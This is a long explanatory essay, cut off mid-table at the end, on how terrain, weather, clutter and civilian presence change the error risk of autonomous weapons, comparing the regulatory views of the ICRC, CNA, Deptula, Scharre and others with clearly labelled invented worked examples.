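# How the operating environment changes the error risk of autonomous weapons

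## Autonomous weapons, their errors and their surroundings

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. That person decides what kind of target it may strike, and usually where and for how long, but does not choose the individual target or the moment of the attack. The danger depends a good deal on where the weapon is used. A commander might reasonably accept such a weapon on an empty glacier and refuse it in a city, even though its sensors, software and warhead are the same in both places.

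A change in surroundings affects how well the weapon can perceive its operating environment, meaning the terrain, weather, light, objects and people around it while it is active. It also affects exposure, meaning the people and objects within the weapon's reach that an error could harm. Cities tend to combine poor perception with high exposure, but the two do not always occur together. A weapon may perceive badly in a place where there is nobody to hurt, or perceive well in a crowded street where even a rare mistake could kill someone.

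### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition above follows the US Department of Defense's, under which an autonomous weapon "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and say the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Human Rights Watch and many states and scholars share it. The definition does not depend on how intelligent the machine is, so it covers landmines, missiles that home in on radar emissions and guns that shoot down incoming missiles, as well as drones with the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) on board. Lundgren and Wood think it is too broad for most regulatory purposes and would add details such as the type of target and the functions that run without a person.

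The crudest weapons show most plainly how surroundings affect the risk of error. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reduces the landmine to a single if-then rule: if the weight on the mine is between two values, detonate. The rule is the same in a fenced strip outside a military base and on the path to a village well, but different people walk in each place, and a pressure plate can't detect who they are.

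The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* excludes from the definition weapons that are autonomous only in navigating or in locking on to a target that a person has already chosen. It also excludes software that only advises a human decision-maker.

Governments have settled on a similar description. An expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, drafted a shared description of lethal autonomous weapons. Its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair told delegates in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*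 transcript. Shortly before the adoption, according to an earlier United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what it was designed for. A weapon that receives only a category of targets, and itself determines which objects in that category to attack, still fits the description. In November 2026 states gave themselves two years to develop an instrument on such weapons and left open whether it will be legally binding, as Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

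### One engagement, step by step

One example is a loitering munition sent to attack tanks. This explosive drone circles over an area until its sensors register a target. Military planners often divide an attack into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, but errors are easier to trace when the stages are sensing, detection, classification, tracking and attack.

An autonomous weapon starts by sensing, and depending on the weapon, its sensors may measure heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or radio signals. Conditions between the sensor and the object, such as rain, dust, darkness or a row of trees, affect these measurements, and the later steps can use only what the sensors pick up.

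In detection, the software separates possible objects from their background. A warm engine is easy to distinguish on bare ice but harder to distinguish in a town in summer, where roofs, generators and parked cars are also warm. Engineers call such background features "clutter", and they can hide a target or resemble one.

The software then classifies each object by comparing it with a target profile, the general sensor pattern that triggers an attack. Boulanin and Verbruggen found in 2017 that target-recognition software had worked on the same principle since the 1970s, checking whether a signature matched a template in a stored library. It used simple criteria, such as shape and height for tanks, speed or radio emissions for missiles, and sound for submarines. Newer software can learn its patterns from examples, but it still has to sort objects by how they appear to a sensor. The surroundings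 affect the risk of error because they may contain objects that resemble the target. According to the ICRC, a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a profile for a type of military submarine, but utility trucks full of fleeing civilians could easily trigger a profile for similar trucks that soldiers have taken over.

Tracking follows the object while it and the drone move. This is fairly easy on open ground. But if a tank passes behind a building and a bus comes out on the other side, the software may apply the label "tank" to the bus, even though it originally classified the tank correctly.

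The attack itself exposes people near the tank to blast and fragments, whether or not they match the target profile or the sensors registered them.

### False positives, missed detections and the threshold between them

Classification software usually scores how well an object fits a target profile rather than giving a yes or no. Engineers set a threshold above which the weapon treats the object as a target. A false positive is a non-target that scores above the threshold. A missed detection is a real object that the system fails to register, or a target, such as a tank, that scores too low. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but causes the system to miss more tanks.

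An example with invented numbers shows how the surroundings affect this trade-off. Suppose the scores of non-targets and targets follow bell curves with averages of 0 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold *t* is 2. The false-positive rate is then 1 − Φ(*t* − non-target average) and the miss rate is Φ(*t* − target average), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. Now suppose that fog blurs the tanks and lowers their average score to 1.5. In a separate case, suppose that the day is clear but the place is full of tank-like machinery, which raises the non-target average to 1.5.

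| Conditions | Threshold | Non-targets classified as targets | Targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air, open ground | 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Fog | 2 | 2.3% | 69.1% |
| Fog, threshold lowered | 0.5 | 30.9% | 15.9% |
| Lookalikes | 2 | 30.9% | 15.9% |
| Lookalikes, threshold raised | 3.5 | 2.3% | 69.1% |

With the threshold left alone, the fog costs the user targets and the lookalikes cost bystanders. Moving the threshold only exchanges one loss for the other. The underlying trouble is that the two curves now overlap more, and no setting can undo that; it takes a better sensor, better software or a different place. Real scores are messier than bell curves, and bad weather in a cluttered place can shift both averages at once. (How many wrong attacks a 2.3 per cent rate produces is another matter, since it depends on how many non-targets come into view.)

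Boulanin and Verbruggen described the same pattern in the weapons of their day. Recognition was reliable in good weather against an uncluttered background, but false detections rose significantly as the weather worsened and the background became more cluttered. They relied on a 2011 review and gave no rates, so their account is evidence of the direction of the effect in older software, but not of its size today.

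The errors discussed so far concern the target, but an autonomous weapon can also fail to detect people near it. A munition might correctly recognise a tank, hit it, and kill a family sheltering behind a wall ten metres away. The usual measure of classification would count this as a perfect performance, even though the weapon failed to detect the family. Boulanin and Verbruggen reported in 2017 that existing systems could not detect whether there were civilians around a target. The systems ignored everything that did not match the target profile, whether it was a child or a boulder.

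A designer could add a second detector that stops the weapon from firing when it finds people near the target. It would protect only the people it could detect. The cautious setting is a high threshold for recognising tanks but a low one for recognising people, so that even a doubtful shape stops the attack. In a busy town such a weapon might hardly ever fire, which is perhaps the right result, but buyers would be reluctant to pay for it.

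An autonomous weapon can also wrongly engage a target that it has perceived correctly. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and returns to purely civilian use before the strike. The bus looks the same throughout, but its legal status changes. People are even harder to classify. The robotic sentry guns that Boulanin and Verbruggen examined could recognise a human being but could not tell a soldier from a civilian, and only one, a retired South Korean model, could recognise arms raised in surrender. The ICRC observes that, to a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle may look much like one bringing a rifle to the shoulder. Better vision alone would not solve this problem, because the weapon's target profile describes appearance, while the lawfulness of an attack depends on the target's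 status and conduct.

### When the place differs from the training data

Fog takes information away, but a new place can cause errors even in clear air if the software was trained somewhere else. Distribution shift is the engineering term for a difference between the data a system was trained on and what it encounters in use. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a targeting model trained in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

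Training rewards a model for using any regularity that separates tanks from other things in its examples. If every example comes from a forest, the model may learn to rely on dark hulls against green or tracks through undergrowth, even if no one intends it. In the desert those cues vanish or appear on the wrong objects. The model still produces scores, but a score of 2 no longer indicates the same likelihood of a tank as it did when the engineers chose the threshold. A high score also does not guarantee that the image resembles the training examples. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite an experiment in which image-recognition software identified meaningless patterns as known objects with over 99 per cent confidence.

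Collecting more varied training data helps, but it may not be enough. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a case in which developers train a weapon on many landscapes but test it only in temperate Europe, adjusting it after each test to do better there. The weapon gradually becomes fitted to the test site, and its performance drops in other landscapes that were in the training data. This case is also hypothetical, but sharp drops in performance outside familiar conditions are well documented in civilian AI.

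The issue mattered less for weapons in 2017, when Boulanin and Verbruggen found that machine learning for target recognition was still confined to experimental research. By 2025, Simmons-Edler and colleagues could cite the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition widely used in Ukraine that reportedly includes AI-based targeting. Landmines and template-matching missiles have no training data, but their designers also made assumptions about where the weapons would be used, and those assumptions can fail in much the same way.

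### What the surroundings consist of

Boulanin and Verbruggen broke the loose term "environment" down into questions, most of them from a standard AI textbook. They ask whether the sensors can observe all of the environment or only part of it, and whether it is known in advance, structured (as a factory floor is), cluttered or changing. They also ask whether the same action always has the same effect there, and whether somebody is trying to defeat the system. Each unfavourable answer makes the environment harder to model beforehand, and so makes reliable autonomy harder to build.

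The features of an operating environment can be loosely grouped by whether they affect what the sensors can observe, how cluttered the place is or how dynamic it is. Weather, light and terrain largely determine how much the sensors can observe, and hills and walls hide what is behind them. The density of objects determines the clutter. People make a place dynamic because they move and react in ways that maps don't record.

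Unlike fog, an enemy can adapt to a weapon's sensors by studying its target profile and then using disguise, jamming or imitation to defeat it. The ICRC concludes that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime. Much of the measured evidence on machine perception comes from civilian driving research, where other road users seldom try to deceive a car's sensors, so those results call for caution.

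The SIPRI factors reasonably omit exposure, because Boulanin and Verbruggen were asking how difficult autonomy is to engineer. Their scheme treats people as unpredictable moving objects. But people affect the risk of wrongful engagement in two ways, because they complicate the scene and because they are the ones who get hurt.

### Three legal duties

International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, imposes three duties on anyone who attacks. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, minimize civilian harm, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

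These duties fall on people, who must carry out much of them early when they use an autonomous weapon. On the ICRC's reading, the user must judge at activation whether every strike that could follow would be lawful, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. That includes knowing how darkness, weather or enemy deception would affect the sensors. Governments disagree about how much of this existing law requires and whether new rules should restrict where the weapons are used. But the expert group's 2025 draft tied legality to location in one respect, by prohibiting use where the weapon's effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances.

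The three duties apply to the errors in different ways. A truck full of refugees that matches the profile raises a problem of distinction. The family behind the wall raises one of proportionality, and whether an attack is proportionate can depend on where it happens, even if the weapon hits exactly what its user intended. Destroying a tank on an empty glacier endangers no civilians, but destroying the same tank in a city street may kill the people in the next building. The user has to take those people into account before launch, without knowing in which street the weapon will strike.

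## Three views on how much the place of use should count

If a user can't know which street a weapon will strike, the simplest answer is to keep it out of towns and cities. Others would decide case by case whether a particular weapon is good enough for a particular place. More pessimistic writers doubt that anyone can make that judgement reliably, even for a desert or the open sea.

Few participants in this debate hold just one of these views. The ICRC, for instance, would confine some autonomous weapons to places without civilians and ban others everywhere.

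### Confining the weapons to places without civilians

The ICRC starts from current military practice. According to its position paper, first published in October 2025 and updated that December, militaries typically use autonomous weapons only against objects such as incoming missiles, radars and warships. Most operate only where there are no civilians, or where the military has put up barriers to keep them out. Many stay in one position, and almost all have an operator who watches in real time and can call off an attack. The exception is landmines, which armies have laid with far less restraint and with humanitarian consequences that the ICRC calls unacceptable.

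The ICRC fears that militaries are also becoming less restrained in how they use other autonomous weapons. They are building AI into targeting, developing swarms, investing in loitering munitions for offensive use, and widening both the types of target and the situations of use. The ICRC is therefore largely asking states to write down their present practices before they abandon them, which makes the proposal easier for militaries to accept than it may sound. However, those practices may reflect the limits of older sensors as much as a settled judgement about where such weapons should be used.

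The legal argument builds on the user's duty to assess, when activating the weapon, every strike it could make. The ICRC treats each engagement as an attack that begins when a person switches the weapon on, although it acknowledges that views differ on this. On its reading, someone who launches a munition capable of ten strikes may have begun ten attacks without knowing the target, time or place of any of them. The user can assess them all only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

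Cities make this especially hard because soldiers and civilians are close together. The ICRC also expects more to change between activation and strike when the area is large, the operation is long or the surroundings are dynamic. Damage can also spread through infrastructure. *Redefining Human Control* (CNA, 2018) describes a coalition airstrike on a bridge in Raqqa, Syria. No civilian deaths were reported, but the bridge carried the city's main water pipe, and an estimated 200,000 people lost access to safe water. A person who chooses a bridge as a target can check what runs through it, but someone who sends a munition to hunt tanks would have to check every bridge a tank might cross.

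The ICRC concludes that a commander who activates a weapon against troop carriers has launched an indiscriminate attack if it is reasonable to expect that civilian vehicles in the area could trigger the weapon. It concludes the same about a commander who doesn't know what else might trigger it. The ICRC compares using a weapon whose effects the user can't anticipate to firing blind.

It therefore calls for a treaty that bans two kinds of autonomous weapon everywhere: those whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. All other autonomous weapons would come under a combination of limits, each removing something the user would otherwise have to foresee.

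| Limit the ICRC proposes | What the user would have less need to foresee |
|---|---|
| Only targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships | Whether a truck or hotel is still in military use when the weapon strikes |
| Limited duration | Who will move into the area later |
| Limited area | How conditions differ from one part of the area to another |
| Limited number of engagements | How often the weapon could repeat a mistake |
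| Only situations without civilians or civilian objects | Which civilians a strike could harm |
| Supervision and a way to deactivate the weapon, or self-destruction where that is not feasible | Every change that might make a later strike unlawful |

The limits on targets and situations address different parts of the risk. Restricting targets to objects that are military by nature should reduce false positives, because these are typically easier to distinguish from civilian objects. Restricting the situations of use reduces exposure to errors.

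Existing treaties already restrict some weapons by place. They limit the use of incendiary weapons within concentrations of civilians and of booby-traps in populated areas. In 1996 states also agreed on rules for landmines, covering fencing, monitoring and how long the mines could remain active. A year later, an overwhelming majority of states decided that such measures were not enough for anti-personnel mines and banned them. The ICRC cites this history in support of a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but it is also a reason for caution about relying on fences to make other autonomous weapons safe.

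CNA, a non-profit American research organisation that analyses military operations, reached a similar starting point by different reasoning. It observed that diplomats often concentrated on the hardest problem, how a weapon in a city could tell civilians from insurgents without uniforms. CNA argued that civilians are rare or easy to identify under water and in air defence. It also considered missiles, military aircraft and armoured vehicles easier to distinguish from civilian objects than other targets. It compared this with the very large bomb that the United States dropped in Afghanistan in 2017, in a place where the US expected no civilians. Using the same bomb in a crowded city would have been "a completely different proposition".

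CNA, however, suggested a "crawl-walk-run" approach, in which militaries first use lethal autonomy where discrimination is simplest, learn from the experience and then evaluate harder settings. The ICRC's limit does not provide for this later expansion. A navy could follow both for years before the two conflicted, perhaps when someone proposed using a weapon with a good record on the open sea in a busy port. That record would be weak evidence of how the weapon would perform there, because the port contains objects it has seldom or never encountered.

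*Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023), written for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, gives three reasons why older air-defence guns such as Goalkeeper and Phalanx have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns. The gun is in a static position, so its user knows roughly where it will apply force. The user is in the same place and can notice changes and switch it off. Its target profile is also simple, because it looks for incoming projectiles in the sky. Kayser and Pletsch argue that mobility makes it harder to predict where and when an attack will happen, and that mobile weapons therefore need limits on duration and area.

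None of these reasons requires the place to be empty. The user of a gun that protects a base beside a town knows the surroundings well, but many people live within the gun's range. A munition that searches a remote plateau for hours may endanger hardly anyone, but its user may know very little about what is there. The case for confinement is strongest where the place is both empty and well understood, and weaker where a military assumes a place is empty because the map shows no villages.

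The ICRC's limit would also exclude far more than cities if states applied it literally. It covers civilian objects as well as civilians, and farmhouses, roads and power lines are normally civilian objects, so little inhabited land would qualify for use. The ICRC may accept that, since it says most autonomous weapons already operate under such conditions, but an army that expects to fight for farmland and towns is unlikely to agree.

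### Judging each use in its context

The retired US Air Force general David Deptula argues in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that restrictions of this kind would put more lives at risk. He points out that the law of armed conflict already governs these weapons, and argues that experienced operators who know the law can use them well. Militaries have used some autonomy in weapons since the torpedoes of the First World War. Russia and China are developing it further, and Deptula thinks a country cannot give up autonomous weapons any more than it could give up combat aircraft.

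The essay's best example comes from Iraq, where Deptula commanded the force that policed the northern no-fly zone. The Iraqi military deliberately placed surface-to-air weapons near sites that the law of war protected. Attacking them with explosives would have been unlawful, so Deptula ordered inert bombs, which destroy by impact alone. He found a lawful way to attack by considering the weapon, the target and the site together. A rule based only on the place would have prohibited the attack. The example supports case-by-case judgement and accurate weapons, but it is much weaker evidence for autonomy because the bombs did not choose their own targets.

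Deptula also argues that autonomous weapons are not indiscriminate because, by definition, they can select targets. This does not follow, because a landmine also selects targets in the sense the definition requires, yet it can't distinguish a soldier from a farmer. Whether a weapon is discriminate depends on how well it selects targets, which can change with where it is used.

US policy likewise relies on judgement rather than a list of permitted places. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, gives guidelines for making failures less likely and less harmful. As Deptula notes, it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Anyone who authorises or operates the weapons must also follow the law of war, safety rules and the rules of engagement. The appropriate level of judgement can therefore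 differ between a glacier and a city, but someone has to work it out each time.

The directive may soon change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) still described the update as pending. The deadline passed in early September, and the department does not appear to have published a new text by early December.

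According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, the memorandum aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing or curtailed human judgement over the use of force. Shorter testing would be a particular problem for a policy of judging each case, because a commander deciding whether a weapon is suitable for a certain street depends on the test results. A rule against use in cities, if commanders obey it, protects people there even when nobody has tested the weapon properly.

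In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, published a survey that gives some evidence of how carefully the Pentagon follows its own guidance. It covered officials from ten military AI projects, including systems for identifying targets, processing surveillance and supporting decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in an operational environment, which may be a sign of care. More worryingly, four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, though some projects were at an early stage. The group that helps teach the principles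 had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, a small staff for a policy that depends on judgement in each case.

In the Netherlands, Herwin Meerveld, an air force officer, and Roy Lindelauf, a professor of data science, have tried to make such judgements more systematic. *Context is Everything* (Meerveld and Lindelauf, 2025) presents the Military AI Responsibility Contextualization (MARC) framework. It sorts military uses of AI by domain (land, sea, air, space or cyberspace), type of operation (offensive or defensive, each with or without physical force, or support) and level of conflict (peace, "grey zone" or high-intensity war). The five domains, five types and three levels make 75 contexts, and Meerveld and Lindelauf want soldiers, engineers, lawyers and ethicists to work out guidelines for each. The journal article behind the framework, *Operationalising responsible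 AI in the military domain* (2025), also rejects a single standard for all uses.

They illustrate the idea with the principle of transparency. An autonomous underwater vehicle receives noisy data and often has to identify a threat immediately, so its operators need to know how confident the software is. A satellite, by contrast, follows a predictable orbit, and decisions about avoiding a collision usually take hours or days, so people have time to examine the calculations in detail before and after the manoeuvre.

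The framework is surprisingly coarse for comparing a glacier with a city, though, because both are on land. An attack on a tank in a high-intensity war falls under the same one of the 75 contexts in either place, so terrain, weather and population can be considered only in the discussion of that context. Meerveld and Lindelauf do note that sensors still can't reliably collect and analyse data in complex urban surroundings, and that satellite navigation can fail between tall buildings.

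They are also stricter about weapons than Deptula is. They write that ethical and legal standards demand full human control over weapon systems in high-intensity combat. People who agree that context should decide can therefore still disagree about whether to use an autonomous weapon at all.

*An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) questions whether autonomous weapons are a useful category for regulation. Engineers can add autonomy to virtually any weapon, and its functions range from planning a robot's path, which few people object to, to picking human targets by their faces, which many people object to. Software that only advises a human commander may fall outside the category and still contribute to a significant increase in civilian deaths.

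Conn and colleagues would assess each capability and its intended use. Their model is aviation, where investigators look for the causes of an accident across the aircraft's whole life, from design to operation. They propose a public international database of capabilities and known risks, and a more detailed, probably confidential record for each weapon, covering design, purchase, testing, training and deployment. The place of use would come up at several points, for instance in asking whether the data reflect the environment where the military will use the system.

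Conn and colleagues consider a weapon that recognises people by face, posture or behaviour. They ask exactly what a recognition rate of 96 per cent means, which must depend partly on where the testers measured it. They also say that a person must decide before the weapon recognises anyone in the field, which assumes that the context stays the same between the decision and the action. The ICRC thinks users can't safely assume this in a city. A database would make the assumption explicit, but someone would still have to decide whether it was true of a given street on a given day.

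### Whether autonomous weapons could spare civilians in cities

Armies fight in cities whether or not they have autonomous weapons, so keeping these weapons out could put civilians at greater risk. Deptula contrasts good sensors, real-time tracking and precision munitions with barrages of unguided artillery. A more accurate weapon can carry a smaller explosive charge, or none. Software is not affected by hunger, lack of sleep or a desire for revenge. An uncrewed aircraft can usually stay over an area longer than a crewed one, so it has more time to observe before it attacks. Deptula makes this case for war in general, but the benefit of a smaller blast would be greatest where many people live close together.

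CNA's work supports part of the argument by showing how often people make mistakes. Misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, and in another, a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a combatant. CNA adds that if autonomous weapons had a lower rate of mistaken attacks than the alternatives, the law might require their use as a feasible precaution. In that case, a treaty that kept them out of cities could forbid the option least dangerous to civilians.

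CNA also reports that a study of operations in Afghanistan found that armed drones had ten times the rate of civilian casualty incidents of crewed aircraft, despite their high-resolution cameras, long endurance and weapons designed to limit collateral damage. Analysts traced the higher rate to the wider targeting process, including a complicated command structure and poor information sharing. The forces using the drones had adopted inadequate procedures because the drones seemed so precise. The finding doesn't give an error rate for autonomous weapons, because people controlled the drones remotely and CNA says the result was specific to that period and setting. But it is a reason not to infer civilian safety from the quality of the sensors and the munition.

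Total civilian harm also depends on how often commanders use the weapon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an autonomous weapon causes half as much civilian harm per strike as the weapon it replaces. If commanders trust it enough to strike three times as often, total harm rises by 50 per cent.

The risk also has to be judged against the alternative weapon. An autonomous munition may well be safer for a city than an artillery barrage, but it is less clear that it would be safer than a similar munition with a person confirming each target. The ICRC argues that if another feasible weapon would let a person intervene before a strike, or allow an effective warning to civilians, the duty of precaution may require the attacker to choose that weapon. The argument for autonomy is stronger when no such weapon is available, for example because jamming has cut the link to the operator.

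Deptula gives no measured rates of civilian harm from autonomous weapons in cities. CNA recommended in 2018 that states compare the rates of mistaken engagements by autonomous and other weapons. Until states make that comparison for urban fighting, the claim that autonomy would spare civilians there is plausible but unproven.

### Doubting that any place is safe enough

Every proposal so far assumes that users can foresee the important failures, either by choosing a simple place or by examining a complicated one. *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), explains that they may not be able to, because in war a weapon often can't collect complete, accurate data that resemble what its developers used. It may therefore perform worse than it did in tests.

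Some of the resulting failures are, in Holland Michel's words, "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". The user can know that the weapon will sometimes fail without knowing when, where or how. A commander who has to assess every possible strike in advance can't assess a failure that nobody has imagined. Choosing an empty place limits whom such a failure could hurt but doesn't prevent the failure. Holland Michel also considers technical and policy remedies, so the study is not an argument that every autonomous weapon is unacceptable.

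In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) focuses more on what happens after a weapon starts to fail. Scharre measures damage potential, the harm a system could do before a person can correct it. This potential depends on the task, the environment and the time until someone intervenes. A self-driving car with a given fault is less hazardous on a closed track than in a crowded street. A weapon that waits for human approval before each attack has a natural fail-safe, because the person can stop it after the first mistake. In the worst case, a fully autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition.

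Weapons of the same type may also share a flaw. Suppose an army has 100 munitions, each with a 1 per cent chance of attacking the wrong object on a given day (again an invented figure). If they fail independently, the army should expect one failure a day, and the chance of ten or more on the same day is less than one in ten million. If instead they all share a flaw, and conditions have a 1 per cent chance of triggering it in all of them on a given day, the average is still one failure a day, but all 100 fail together on about one day in a hundred.

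The operating environment could easily be the shared trigger. A bank of fog can cover every munition along a front, and an unfamiliar type of civilian vehicle can confuse all of them. Tests of a single munition might estimate the average error rate fairly and still miss this danger, which is one reason a low error rate is not enough to show that a fleet is safe.

Scharre adds that accidents are bound to happen eventually in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Better design, testing and training make them rarer but can't eliminate them. Scharre warns of weapons attacking friendly forces on a large scale, and of mistaken attacks that escalate a crisis. Both could happen where there are no civilians. An attack on the wrong warship at sea that started a war could do more harm than many errors in a town.

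Scharre nevertheless accepts that militaries could probably use some autonomous weapons lawfully against military vehicles, or in places without civilians such as under the sea, within strict enough limits of time and space, and advises them to combine people and machines whenever possible. Someone who concludes that no place is safe enough goes further than Scharre, and has to show that the remaining risk in even the emptiest places outweighs any military benefit. Accidents are inevitable over a long enough period, but that is not enough to show this, because they could still be rare or minor, and weapons under direct human control have accidents too.

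Some governments have gone further and called for a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons. CNA counted about two dozen by 2018. Campaigners' proposals can be narrower than a total ban. Kayser and Pletsch, who draw on discussions within PAX and the Stop Killer Robots campaign, would prohibit any autonomous weapon that doesn't allow meaningful human control and regulate the others. Their test is whether users understand what might trigger the weapon, know the context in which it will operate and can limit its functioning. A weapon that makes any of these impossible would be unacceptable on any terrain.

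Kayser and Pletsch would also prohibit all autonomous weapons that target people. One reason is that a person's legal status can change with the context and with what the person does. Another is that facial recognition and other AI may be biased against groups that already suffer discrimination. Their main reason is moral. They believe that it undermines human dignity to attack people on the basis of a simplified profile, without a human making the moral decision. This objection would hold even if the weapon correctly identified an enemy soldier alone on a glacier, so evidence about how fog or crowds affect errors could not answer it.

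### The questions that divide them

Most of the other disagreements are at least partly about facts, such as how much bad weather and clutter increase errors. If the increase is small, the place matters mainly because of the people in it, and a good map of where civilians are might be almost enough to decide where a weapon may be used. If the increase is large, permission to use a weapon in an area would do little to limit the risk without conditions on the weather, the light and the objects around the target.

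It is also unclear whether emptier places are easier for the weapons. A sea or desert may have few people and still be hard to observe. A weapon might then make more mistakes there than its users expected, and the likely victims would include their own forces. CNA's proposal to start in emptier places, and much of the appeal of confinement, depends on places with few people also being easy for the weapons to perceive.

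Better sensors and training data might make autonomous weapons perform nearly as well in cities as on open ground, as Deptula hopes. A permanent limit on where they can be used would then do more harm than good. If the gap narrows in tests but remains in unfamiliar streets, the ICRC's caution will look better justified. Even high accuracy would not by itself resolve Scharre's worry that, on rare occasions, a whole fleet could fail at once.

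Finally, limits protect people only if they hold in use. Confining a weapon to an area fails if a drone drifts out, if refugees walk in, or if a commander under pressure decides that a village is empty enough. Judging each case is no safer in this respect, because a commander's judgement applies only to the conditions the commander assumed. If neither the weapon nor its user detects that those conditions have changed, even a careful decision at launch may not protect anyone an hour later.

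## The same weapon on a glacier, at sea and in a city: a worked comparison

The three views disagree partly about quantities, so even invented numbers help to compare them. We can place the same weapon in different environments and count how many things it would attack by mistake in each. Changing the error rate and the exposure one at a time shows how much each contributes to that count.

### Which parts of the risk change with the place

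In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues divide risk into hazard (the source of possible harm), exposure (everything within its reach), vulnerability (whatever makes those people or things easier to harm) and response (the measures that reduce the risk). They adapted this scheme from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change because climate risks and weapon risks both depend heavily on context and on how several factors interact. The examples in the table are theirs, and the last column applies them to a weapon that a military moves from a glacier to a city.

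| Part of the risk | Examples | What changes in the city |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Autonomy, explosive charge, range, ability to recognise targets | Recognition may get worse; the rest stays the same |
| Exposure | Civilians, troops, bridges, power plants, groundwater | Nearly everything |
| Vulnerability | People who can't move away, lack information about the weapon or depend on medical devices | Depends on who lives there |
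| Response | Fail-safes, warnings, software boundaries, remote deactivation, time limits | The equipment stays the same but may work less well |

Blanchard and colleagues list recognition under hazard, as if it belonged to the weapon, but it also depends on the surroundings. The parts of the risk can also interact. For instance, if a tall building blocks the radio link, the operator may lose the ability to call off an attack just after the software has mistaken a bus for a tank. Blanchard and colleagues therefore assess a particular technical configuration in a particular context, which means that a weapon has no single level of risk that applies everywhere.

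### One weapon in three places

Suppose that a drone can hunt tanks on land and warships at sea. In clear weather it detects 95 per cent of targets and wrongly classifies 1 per cent of non-targets as targets. It examines each object once and attacks everything that it classifies as a target. All these figures are invented, as are the ones for fog further on. Two formulas give the results:

Expected wrongful engagements = non-targets examined × false-positive rate

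Share of attacks that are correct = true detections ÷ (true detections + false positives)

At sea the drone finds 10 warships and 10 other vessels. On average it makes 9.5 correct attacks and 0.1 wrong ones, so 99 per cent of its attacks are correct. In the city there are 10 tanks among 9,990 other objects. The drone again makes 9.5 correct attacks, but also about 100 wrong ones, so only 9 per cent of its attacks are correct. On the glacier it finds 10 tanks and 10 boulders. Its error rate is the same as at sea, but no error can hit a civilian because there are none there.

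The drone and its error rate are the same in each setting, but the base rate differs. This is the share of real targets among all the objects the drone examines, and it is one in two at sea and one in a thousand in the city. People tend to overlook base rates. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a paper on spotting malicious computer commands, uses Axelsson's example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test with a 1 per cent false-positive rate. Testing 10,000 people would produce about 100 false alarms and at most one real case, yet most people hear "1 per cent" and assume that a positive result is probably right.

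The paper recommends accepting more false alarms to avoid missing real attacks, because human analysts can sift through the alerts. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) also measures the burden of false alarms in analysts' time. No analyst checks an autonomous weapon's alerts before it strikes, so each of the 100 false alarms in the city leads to a strike.

In *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, a paper from the US Air Force Institute of Technology, Jacques (2002) calculates the false attack rate per square kilometre as the density of confusable objects multiplied by the chance of a false attack on each. The density depends on the target and the terrain, while the chance per object depends on the sensor and its software. For example, Jacques expects far fewer false attacks when a weapon searches for a Scud missile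 launcher in the desert than when it searches for a command van around a highway junction.

Now suppose that fog reduces detection to 70 per cent and raises the false-positive rate to 5 per cent.

| Place and weather | Correct attacks | Wrong attacks | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea or glacier, clear | 9.5 | 0.1 | 99% |
| Sea or glacier, fog | 7 | 0.5 | 93% |
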